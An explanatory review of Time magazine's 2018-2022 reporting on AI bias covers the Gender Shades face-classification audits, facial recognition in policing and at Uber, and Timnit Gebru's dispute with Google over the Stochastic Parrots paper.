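# Time magazine's reporting on AI bias, facial recognition and the workers behind AI, 2018 to 2022

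## Background: what Time published and the ideas a reader needs

Time is an American news magazine founded in 1923. Between 2018 and 2022 it changed owners and published several pieces on harm AI was already causing. They covered software that makes more mistakes with some people's faces than with others', facial recognition surveillance, Google's treatment of an internal critic, and the low-paid work that keeps social media platforms and AI systems usable.

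### Owner, pieces and formats

At the end of January 2018, Meredith Corporation, the publisher of *Better Homes & Gardens*, completed its purchase of Time's parent company, Time Inc. Meredith wanted magazines for American women and soon put the news and sports titles up for sale. In September, Meredith Corporation (2018) announced that Marc Benioff, founder of the business software company Salesforce, and Lynne Benioff would buy Time for $190 million in cash. The deal had closed by 1 November, according to a second company release, *Meredith Finalizes Sale Of TIME Media Brand To Marc And Lynne Benioff* (2018).

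The Benioffs bought the magazine personally, and Salesforce had no part in the purchase. Meredith stated that the couple would stay out of journalistic decisions, and Time's editor-in-chief, Edward Felsenthal, told staff that they would hold it as a family investment without running it. The ownership matters a little here because a technology founder now owned a magazine that went on to report critically on technology companies. In Columbia Journalism Review's *A new moment for Time* (2018), Pete Vernon compared the sale to Jeff Bezos's ownership of the *Washington Post* and noted that Benioff was promising the same hands-off approach. These assurances all came from parties to the sale, and none of the pieces listed below concerns Salesforce, so they don't show whether the promise was kept.

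Vernon also said Time's print circulation was 2.3 million in June 2018, down from 3 million a year before. Meredith said the magazine's combined print and online audience was more than 100 million.

The main pieces, in order, are these:

- **7 February 2019.** The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, in *Artificial Intelligence Has a Problem With Gender and Racial Bias*, argued in a guest essay that commercial face-analysis software fails darker-skinned women most often.
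- **April 2021.** Time put Clearview AI, a face-identification company, on its first list of the 100 most influential companies, as Clearview AI (2021) announced.
- **October 2021.** Time reported on Uber drivers and couriers in Britain who could not work after the company's selfie check failed to recognise them.
- **18 January 2022.** The magazine profiled an AI researcher who had left Google in a dispute, in *Timnit Gebru on Not Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI*.
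- **14 February 2022.** The reporter Billy Perrigo, in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, described the pay and conditions of Facebook's content moderators in Nairobi.
- **3 March 2022.** Perrigo, in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*, reported that their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, was raising their pay.
- **11 May 2022.** Perrigo, in *Meta Accused Of Human Trafficking and Union-Busting in Kenya*, reported a former moderator's lawsuit against Sama and Facebook's parent company.

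Buolamwini's essay appeared in Time Ideas, a section for outside contributors, with a notice that opinions there "do not necessarily reflect the views of TIME editors". Its claims are therefore hers. The Uber report and Perrigo's articles are staff reporting, for which Time is responsible. The Uber report includes the company's emailed reply.

Time also publishes the Time 100 lists, which began as an annual list of influential people and later expanded to other categories. According to Clearview AI, the magazine chose the companies list by collecting nominations from its editors, correspondents and industry experts, then weighing each company's relevance, impact, innovation, leadership, ambition and success, none of which involves testing what the company sells.

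In September 2023, Time published a list of the 100 most influential people in AI, which included both Buolamwini and Gebru (Perkins, 2023, *Technology and Society Grantees Included in TIME Magazine's 100 Most Influential People*). The 2025 edition included Paola Ricaurte, who works on the AI industry's exploitation of marginalised communities, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025).

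### Bias, faces and hidden work

Algorithmic bias is a system's tendency to make more errors, or more harmful ones, for some groups of people than for others. A single accuracy figure can hide it. Suppose a company tests a face system on 1,000 people, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one, and the system gets 950 of them right. The company can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But if 18 of the 50 mistakes fall on the large group and 32 on the small one, the error rate is 2% for the large group and 32% for the small one, which is sixteen times as high.

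The headline figure also depends on whom the company chose to test. If it tests the same software on 500 people from each group, the software makes 10 mistakes on the first group and 160 on the second, so its accuracy drops to 83%. If it tests 990 people from the first group and only 10 from the second, accuracy climbs to nearly 98%. The mix of test faces therefore matters, and Buolamwini found that women of colour made up less than 5% of one government set.

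The press uses "facial recognition" for three different tasks. Gender classification software guesses whether a face is male or female. Face verification software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. Uber uses verification when a driver logs in, comparing a selfie with the photograph on file, as Computer Weekly explained in *Unionised drivers call on Microsoft to suspend Uber's Face API licences*. Face identification software searches a whole database for the person in one photograph, such as a suspect. Strictly, only verification and identification are facial recognition, because only they concern who somebody is.

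Verification and identification errors also differ, and they harm different people. A driver whom verification wrongly rejects loses a shift or an account. When identification produces a false match, police may look for someone who had nothing to do with the crime. An error rate from a test of gender classification doesn't measure how often either of these happens, although it may be a reason to investigate.

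Newspapers and magazines seldom distinguish between the terms. The Law Society of Ireland's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system* (2021) calls the Uber check a "facial-recognition system", while Computer Weekly uses "recognition" only for searches of many faces. Time's own report on the drivers used "facial verification", "facial recognition" and "facial identification" for the same selfie check.

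Content moderation is reviewing what users post and removing what breaks the law or a platform's rules. Data labelling is marking examples by hand so that an AI system can learn from them, for instance by drawing a box around every pedestrian in a street photograph. The issue with both is harm to the people who do the work, not algorithmic bias.

### The debate before 2019

Other publications had reported on AI bias before Time did. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, did the most to bring the subject to public attention. It was about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The vendor, Northpointe, calculates the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. Courts in several states used such scores when setting bail or sentencing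 defendants.

For Broward County in Florida, the reporters obtained the scores of over 7,000 people whom police had arrested in 2013 or 2014, and looked up who faced new charges within two years. They began their article with a striking pair. Brisha Borden, who is Black and had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8 out of 10; Vernon Prater, who is white and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later Prater was back in prison and Borden had no new charges. A hand-picked pair cannot establish a rate, however, and ProPublica's case rests on its count:

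| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk label | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Did reoffend, but had a lower-risk label | 47.7% | 28.0% |

Overall, the program was right about 61% of the time, and at roughly the same rate for Black and white defendants. But Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labeled higher-risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more often labeled lower-risk. After ProPublica adjusted for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

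Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, rejected the conclusion. In *Response to ProPublica*, a summary of its reply, the company objected that the reporters had ignored the different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. It said the scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants when analyzed with what it considered the correct statistics. It also alleged several technical errors. ProPublica conceded one, overlapping time intervals for four of 10,985 defendants in one analysis, but replied that leaving those cases out would not change the result.

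The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both sides could be right about their figures. Northpointe's standard was predictive parity: among people with a high-risk label, the same share should reoffend whatever their race. ProPublica's was error rate balance: among people who do not reoffend, the same share should wrongly get the high-risk label, and among people who do, the same share should wrongly escape it. Chouldechova connected the two in one equation:

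FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are correct. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders who wrongly get the label, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who don't get it. In the Broward data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which makes the first factor about 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. So even if PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, FPR would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. As long as the base rates differ, no imperfect score can meet both standards.

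COMPAS may still be unfair. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. When a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates mean unequal penalties for people who would not have reoffended. The base rates are also open to question because they record new charges. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the base rates include that difference. But ProPublica's subtitle called the software "biased against blacks" without qualification, which is true under one reasonable definition of fairness and false under another.

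Little of this dispute reached the wider debate. In *When the robot doesn't see dark skin*, a New York Times essay of 21 June 2018, Buolamwini wrote that research had shown sentencing software to be biased against Black people. She also described putting on a white mask so that face software would detect her, a story she told again in Time more than seven months later.

Others also wrote about these subjects. An earlier New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, dismissed worry about machines smarter than humans as a distraction from discrimination that was already happening. In 2018 the scholar Safiya Noble published *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book on racism in search engines. She later received a MacArthur Foundation fellowship for this and other work. Hendrix (2022), in *The Sunday Show*, traced reporting on content moderators back ten years, to Adrian Chen's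 Gawker story about a Moroccan man who screened Facebook posts for $1 an hour, and to Sarah T. Roberts's 2014 dissertation.

### Did coverage of AI harm rise?

Time's reporting may be part of a rise in critical coverage of AI, for which there is decent evidence in the press in general. Leila Ouchchy, who studied media coverage of AI ethics with Veljko Dubljević, told NC State University (2020) that the number of articles on the subject had risen sharply in recent years. Ethics became a much more common topic in major American newspapers between 2017 and 2018, though most of the articles raised general questions rather than examining a particular issue. Coverage of AI of every kind was growing over the same period, so ethics may not have taken up a larger share of it.

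*The news framing of artificial intelligence* covers a larger sample of 3,098 articles over about a decade, but they come from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, not Time. The researchers used word lists to find references to four risks: surveillance, data bias, cyber-war and cyber-crime, and information disorder. Word lists can find articles that mention bias but can't show whether the reporter investigated anything.

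The dates of the seven listed pieces are very weak evidence that Time's coverage of AI as a whole turned toward harm. The list has one piece from 2019, none from 2020, two from 2021 and four from the first five months of 2022, but three of those last four follow a single story, and all seven are on the list because of their subject. Showing such a turn would require counting everything Time published on AI each year and working out what share of it dealt with harm.

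## Measured errors and reported cases: facial recognition in Time

Joy Buolamwini's guest essay of February 2019 begins with the story of the white mask, which dates from 2015, when she was a graduate student at MIT. She called the bias behind it the "coded gaze". She used another term, "exclusion overhead", for the burden on people of adapting to systems whose makers did not have them in mind.

She reported that companies' software misidentified the gender of at most 1% of lighter-skinned men and up to 35% of darker-skinned women. She called for a moratorium on police use of face analysis and recognition, and for companies to join her Safe Face Pledge, which aims to prevent lethal uses of the technology and limit its abuse. Three companies had agreed to sign, though she didn't name them.

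The argument moves between three different tasks. The mask story is about face detection, which is determining whether a picture contains a face. The percentages are for gender classification, while police mostly want identification. Amazon would later criticize this move from one task to another.

### The two audits

The 35% figure comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who was then at Microsoft, one of the companies they tested. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The paper classed types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

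In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. So only the second study tested Amazon. The error rates were:

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
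|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | – | – | – | – | 22.5% |

The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, and IBM's software misclassified roughly 94 of them. Poor photographs don't explain the result. The pictures from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, but South Africa's were consistent and included people of many skin types. On the South African faces alone, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no other mistakes.

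The cause of the errors is less clear. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so skin colour cannot be the only cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that face shape or ways of presenting gender might matter, and Muthukumar and colleagues later pointed to face shape and make-up.

The second audit, shown in the last column of the table, came out in late January 2019, about two weeks before the Time essay. It showed that Microsoft and Face++ had nearly closed the gap and that IBM had halved its error rate. Buolamwini didn't mention these results in the essay, so readers couldn't tell from it that her 35% figure, which was correct for 2017, was out of date for every company in the first audit.

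The improvement also supports her case, since the companies she had named got better while two she hadn't named lagged behind. Communications of the ACM cautioned that this does not prove the first audit caused the change. But *Saving Face* (2020) reports a similar pattern. Clarifai's gender classifier, which nobody had publicly audited before, had notably larger gaps between groups than Amazon's and Microsoft's.

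Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) reported in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* that Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women on the parliamentary photographs had fallen to 3.3%. They warned that companies might by then have trained their software on those faces. On a separate set of mugshot-style photographs, Amazon's software was wrong for 7.1% of African American women and 0.5% of white men.

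### From guessing gender to finding suspects

Amazon, which had sold its face software, Rekognition, to police, rejected the second audit within a day of the press coverage. Matt Wood, who ran AI at the company's cloud division, AWS, wrote the reply, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly objected that guessing gender and matching faces are separate features with different technology and training data, so errors in one can't measure the accuracy of the other.

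Wood also objected that the researchers had used a version that predated a major update in November 2018, and that they had not stated their confidence threshold, the score below which a user discards a result. Amazon advises police to set it at 99%. Amazon tested the new version on 12,000 faces from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference between the groups in the accuracy of gender classification. In a recognition test against a million other faces, photographs of parliamentarians produced no false matches at the 99% threshold.

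The threshold does make a large difference. IBM reran the parliamentary test on its updated product and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% Buolamwini and Raji had measured. The rate was lower because IBM counted only results above 99% confidence. But a high threshold reduces errors partly by leaving some faces unclassified. In 2017 IBM's software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so they would have made up more of the unclassified faces. Amazon's own tests are hard to judge because Wood gave no error rates for each group.

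Police do not always require a 99% match. A sheriff's office in Oregon used Rekognition to find the likeliest matches among about 350,000 mugshots, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Such a search can rank someone first even when the culprit's photo isn't in the collection. Chris Adzima, an analyst at the office, said the software's bias did not affect police action because a human made the final decision.

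Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 AI researchers asked Amazon in April 2019 to stop selling the software to police. The researchers replied to Wood that bias in one system was "cause for concern in the other". This claim is modest and fair. Wood was right on the narrow point, and Buolamwini and Gebru had already left verification and identification to future work.

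Buolamwini went further in her written testimony for the House hearing *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019). She wrote that a coin toss gets gender right half the time, while identification requires finding one face among thousands or millions. But the two tasks don't depend on the same features, even though this comparison makes identification sound harder. Short hair, for example, might cause a gender classifier to misclassify a woman without making her look like any particular stranger.

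Qiu and colleagues tested the connection between gender classification errors and face recognition errors on about 127,000 photographs of African American and white people. They recorded which photographs a gender classifier got wrong, then used recognition software to compare the photographs in pairs. When two photographs showed different people and the classifier had got only one wrong, the software scored them as less similar than when the classifier had got both right, so a false match was less likely. Pairs in which the classifier had got both wrong scored as more similar, but they were rare.

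The result was the opposite for two photographs of the same person. The system was more likely to miss the match if the classifier got that person's gender right in some pictures and wrong in others. Gender classification errors therefore tend to go with the mistake that locks a driver out of an app, but they are a poor guide to the mistake that sends police after the wrong person.

Besides gender classification, Buolamwini's essay cited a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had used Rekognition to compare all 535 members of Congress with mugshots and got 28 false matches. The ACLU found that 11 of the 28, or 39%, were people of colour, who held about a fifth of the seats. That works out at a false match rate of about 10% for non-white members and 4% for white ones. Gizmodo mistakenly gave 39% as the error rate for non-white members, which would have meant around 42 false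 matches among them alone. Amazon again replied that police should use a higher threshold.

Much stronger evidence came in December 2019 from NIST, the US government's standards institute, which had tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs. In verification, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In identification tests on 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database, NIST found more false positives for African American women, according to the summary in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019). Some algorithms did not have this gap, and the fairest were also among the most accurate.

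SIA (2020), the security industry's trade association, said the same report confirmed that the technology worked far better across racial groups than the press had reported. Error rates can be low for every group and still differ greatly between groups. If software wrongly matches one pair in a million for white faces and one in 10,000 for Black faces, a search that compares a face with a million mugshots would return, on average, one false candidate in the first case and 100 in the second.

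By the end of 2019, a different measurement by NIST supported Buolamwini's worry about police use better than her essay had. But NIST's figures describe the software of that time, and police may now use products with much smaller gaps.

Figures from actual police work can also be misread. Buolamwini told Congress that South Wales Police had a false-positive identification rate of 91%. This meant that 91% of the software's alerts were wrong, not that it wrongly flagged 91% of passers-by. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on a watch list, and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Even if it catches all 20, about 100 of its 120 alerts will be false. Police would still be stopping mostly innocent people, but as much because wanted people are rare as because the software makes mistakes.

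### Surveillance that works

More accurate software would not help the people in Time's 21 November 2019 feature on China, *'The Entire System Is Designed to Suppress Us.'* (Campbell, 2019). The feature describes how the authorities in Xinjiang used cameras, identity checks, phone searches and compulsory biometric samples against Uighurs and other mostly Muslim groups. A police app flagged people for behaviour such as growing a beard or leaving home by the back door. The feature cites a UN estimate of one million people in "re-education centers".

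Its best evidence is testimony, including that of Bakitali Nur, a fruit and vegetable exporter. He told Time that he spent a year in a room with seven other inmates, where they had to sit still on plastic stools for 17 hours at a stretch while four cameras recorded them. After his release, the authorities put a camera opposite his house, and a policeman phoned him whenever he went near the front door. Campbell also saw a face-scanning booth at a market in the town of Hotan. When it was slow to process Campbell's face, Han Chinese women in the queue told the operator to let the foreigner through because he was "not a Uighur".

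China denied abusing human rights and said it was fighting terrorism, separatism and extremism. Campbell also quoted residents of Chongqing who wanted more cameras. The claim that a computer algorithm had "arrested, tried and convicted" many detainees goes beyond the evidence in the article. Human Rights Watch's analysis of the police app, which Campbell cites, supports a narrower claim, that the software picked people out and officers questioned them.

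The article's discussion of accuracy is weaker. Campbell wrote that facial recognition software had correctly identified white men 99% to 100% of the time and women of colour as little as 65% of the time. These figures are the *Gender Shades* error rates converted to accuracy rates, but *Gender Shades* tested how accurately software classified faces by gender, not how accurately it identified people.

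### Uber's selfie checks

Time made the same mistake in its October 2021 feature on Uber drivers and couriers in Britain, and more of that story depended on it. Uber's selfie check used Microsoft's software, and Time reported that in 2018 a similar version had failed for a fifth of darker-skinned women and about one in 17 darker-skinned men. Those figures are Microsoft's 2017 results for gender classification, 20.8% and 6.0%, but Uber's check was face verification. The figure for women was also long out of date. VentureBeat had reported that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.5% at the 2018 retest.

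Better evidence for the drivers' complaint came from a US government-backed study of 11 commercial recognition systems, which Buolamwini had described in her May 2019 testimony. The systems were slower and less accurate for people with darker skin. Two pictures of the same person tended to get a lower similarity score if that person had darker skin, and a verification system rejects people when the score is too low. The study covered the same task as Uber's check, comparing two pictures of a person, but it does not give a failure rate for that check.

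The feature's main case is Abiodun Ogunyemi, a Black Uber Eats courier in Manchester with three children. Uber blocked his account in March 2021 after rejecting his photograph, and he fell behind on his mortgage. Months later, the company told him that a staff member had rejected the picture through "human error". He sent another, which Uber also rejected. If Uber's explanation is true, a person made at least one of the decisions that kept him from working.

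The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain told Time that 35 drivers had reported similar problems. These reports justify an investigation but do not establish bias. About nine in ten private hire drivers in London are Black, Asian or of mixed ethnicity, so even a check that failed equally often for everyone would mostly lock out drivers from those groups. Establishing bias would require knowing how often the check rejected genuine drivers in each group, and Time's article does not include those figures.

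Uber replied that the check protected users and that "robust human review" kept the algorithm from deciding anyone's livelihood on its own. It did not comment on Ogunyemi's case. Microsoft had told another union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union, that it was testing the software for fairness and for accuracy across demographic groups. Uber had a reason to check identities, because London's transport authority had found more than 14,000 trips with drivers who were using other people's accounts.

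Buolamwini had raised the complaint in June 2019, in her testimony for the House hearing *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where she used Uber's check as an example of the exclusion overhead. One transgender driver had faced more than 100 checks in 18 months, and a driver had to pull over for each one. She also described William Fambrough's lawsuit, which accused Uber of favouring white drivers. Time later reported that Fambrough had lightened his photographs so that the software could detect him in the dark, that Uber had called them fraudulent, and that his claim had failed.

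In a British case that ended better for the worker, Uber Eats removed a Black courier, Pa Edrissa Manjang, from its platform because of "continued mismatches" between his selfies and the photograph on file. He sued for race discrimination with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union and Britain's equality commission. Uber settled before the final hearing and he went back to work, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Uber Eats compensates driver after its AI facial recognition tool discriminated*. The law firm's headline states that the tool discriminated, but because of the settlement no tribunal decided whether it had.

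### Police use since 2020

In June 2020, during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, three of the audited companies limited police access to their facial recognition technology. IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Police could still buy from specialist suppliers, including Clearview AI.

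Later that month the New York Times reported the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area. Software had matched a still from a shop's security video to his driving licence photograph, and in January 2020 Detroit police arrested him on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. Buolamwini and Gebru had warned in 2018 that a confident misidentification from security footage could lead to a false accusation.

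The case also undermines Adzima's assurance about human decisions. The security contractor who picked Williams out of a photo line-up had not seen the theft and had only watched the video. Time was late to cover the case, publishing an essay by Williams in 2024. That year Detroit settled his lawsuit and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that directly followed one.

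By the end of 2025, Congress had not passed the moratorium Buolamwini wanted, so the rules for American police varied by state and city. Britain is expanding police use of the technology, and in August 2025 its government announced ten more vans with live facial recognition cameras. The European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as searches for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, the method that led Detroit police to Williams.

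## Testimony and honours: Timnit Gebru, Google and the Time 100 lists

Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, joined Google in September 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She left on 2 December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to process and produce language. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Time profiled her in January 2022 and later put her on two of its lists.

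### How Gebru left Google

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and the two started a paper with Mitchell and several others. The subject was relevant to Google's business because a language model called BERT already helped to run its search engine. Simonite (2021) reconstructed the events for Wired in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* and reported that managers knew about the paper early. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told Gebru in October that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

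Gebru submitted the draft for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day, according to Vice. Dean later complained that Google requires two weeks for review, and that the authors had sent the paper to a conference without waiting for comments. Google employees who supported Gebru replied that most approvals come just before a deadline and 41% come after it. If their figures are right, she broke a rule that Google seldom enforced.

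On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, called a video meeting at a few hours' notice and told Gebru to retract the paper by 27 November or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, then read her a list of objections that he had instructions not to send her. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply in which she asked how she might revise the paper. On 30 November Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn it or removed the names, as Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020).

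On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was stable. In the other, to a mailing list for women and their allies at Google's AI lab, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

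Kacholia rejected the offer the next day. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", and that parts of the mailing-list message were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru first heard the news from a member of her team, who messaged her, "You resigned??"

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* gives the full text of the mailing-list message, which doesn't mention resigning, and of Dean's email to staff on 3 December. It does not include the email with Gebru's conditions, which outsiders know only from each side's description. The two descriptions agree on the main point, that she would leave at a later date if Google refused.

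Google treats this conditional offer as a resignation, which it accepted. Gebru replied in a tweet, reprinted in alphabetworkers' *Black Lives Apparently Don't Matter*, that she "hadn't resigned" and had "asked for simple conditions first". Vice wrote that California law counts a worker as fired if she gives a leaving date and the employer ends the job at once. Gebru had offered to agree on a date but hadn't named one, so the rule may not fit her case exactly. "Fired" still seems the more accurate word, because Google chose the day, 2 December, and gave her conduct as the reason, though it omits that she had herself raised the possibility of leaving.

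It is less certain that the paper caused Gebru's departure. She first said that Dean had fired her "for my email to Brain women and Allies", according to Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email*. Two weeks later she told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think the outcome was only about the paper. Simonite could not establish who had decided to suppress the paper, or why. One Google employee told him that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf battle with rival ethics groups at Google, and one researcher there called Gebru's behaviour "very far outside the norm".

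By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had used a script to collect her notes on alleged discrimination from her work email, and accused her of taking confidential documents. Dean later said he was sorry that Google had not handled Gebru's departure "with more sensitivity". Bengio left for Apple.

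### The paper and its critics

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used earlier findings, rather than new experiments, to argue against making language models ever bigger. BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Google's Switch-C, from early 2021, had 1.57 trillion. The published paper lists Bender, Gebru, a University of Washington graduate student and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", so Google's name doesn't appear beside any author.

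The paper's best-supported argument is that a huge collection of web text is not necessarily representative. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filters can narrow the range further. One widely used data set left out every page containing any of about 400 banned words. Most of the words were about sex, so the filter probably also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as a team can document.

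"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" states that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training data than in the general population. The figures on who writes online make this plausible, but the paper doesn't compare the two rates.

Google complained that Gebru and her co-authors had ignored recent work on reducing bias. Companies have since applied that work to their products by training chatbots further on human feedback, and the chatbots rarely produce the open abuse that GPT-3 did. Subtler bias has proved harder to remove. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs in hypothetical decisions, even when the same models said favourable things about Black people if asked directly. The demand for documentation has also lasted. Since August 2025 the European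 Union has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data, which is much less than Gebru and her co-authors wanted.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" questioned whether even large companies could afford to retrain models often enough to keep up with changes in language and social attitudes. That prediction has held up poorly, since companies now release new models every few months and connect them to web search.

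The draft paper cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure, which automatically tried out many model designs, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Dean objected that the draft disregarded later research "showing much greater efficiencies". MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that the draft mentioned some work on smaller models that needed less computing power, and Bender said she was open to adding references.

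Dean was right about the 284-tonne estimate. In April 2021 David Patterson, Dean and other researchers calculated from Google's records that it was about 88 times too high for the procedure as Google had run it. Gebru could not have cited this in 2020, because Google had not yet published it. Missing references are an odd reason to withdraw a paper when the authors could have added them. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

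The broader worry about energy looks stronger now than in 2021. Efficiency has improved, but use has grown faster. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Bender and colleagues also warned that running a model could eventually use much more energy than training it.

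Yoav Goldberg, a computational linguist, argued in January 2021 that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was wrong to focus on the size of language models, because biased text and careless use do harm whatever the size. He considered the question in its subtitle, whether language models can be too big, mostly beside the point. He also objected that the paper took a political position, that models should reflect the world as it ought to be, without presenting the alternative of modelling language as people use it. His criticism about size is fair for stereotypes and misinformation but weaker for documentation, since people can read and describe a small data set but not half a trillion words.

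"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also suggested that chasing scores with larger models might be "misdirected research effort" and draw people away from better methods, though it called this "far from clear". Events have gone against that view, as larger models with better training methods led to systems that write software and prove new mathematical theorems.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its most famous argument. A language model, as the paper defines it, learns only to predict text. Language pairs words with meanings, but the training data contains only the words, so the model has no access to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to assuming that somebody intended to tell them something. The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot", a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability.

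Their evidence was partly experimental. Researchers had shown that some models passed comprehension tests by using accidental clues in the questions, and did worse without them. These results cover only the models and tests studied, so the general claim depends on the argument that nothing can learn meaning from text alone.

An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2022 counts against that argument. They trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could also work out from its internal activity which pieces stood where, and when they changed that activity, its predictions changed to match the altered board. Bender and colleagues had written that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", but in the very small world of Othello, training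 a model to predict sequences was enough to produce one.

The mathematics of 2026 is even harder to reconcile with the description of language models as parrots. A proof fails if a single necessary step is wrong, and computers have checked some of the new proofs line by line. The models are not putting words together haphazardly. Bender and her co-authors could answer that today's systems also learn from whether their answers are correct, so they are no longer language models in the paper's sense. That would preserve the 2021 argument, but it would no longer apply to the systems people now use. Bender has not narrowed her argument in this way, and in *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna still describe chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text.

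A more modest part of the argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" still holds. The paper raised the concern that fluent text can enter a conversation without anyone being responsible for its truth, and better mathematics doesn't change that.

### Time's profile of January 2022

Other publications had already covered the emails, the draft paper and Gebru's departure from Google when Time published Billy Perrigo's profile, *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022). The profile adds an interview and a clear account of how Gebru's thinking had changed. It gives both versions of her exit and the main terms of her offer, but its coverage of the paper is one-sided. It gives Google's objections one sentence, in brackets, and quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who ran an AI ethics team at Twitter, calling the paper "essentially canon".

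The profile's main idea is that asking whether a system is biased is too narrow. Gebru wanted people to ask who builds AI, who benefits and who decides what it is for. Those questions apply to surveillance like Xinjiang's no matter how accurate the software is. She told European lawmakers that the best protection against unsafe AI was "curbing the power of the companies who develop it", and she wanted stronger legal protection for workers who speak up.

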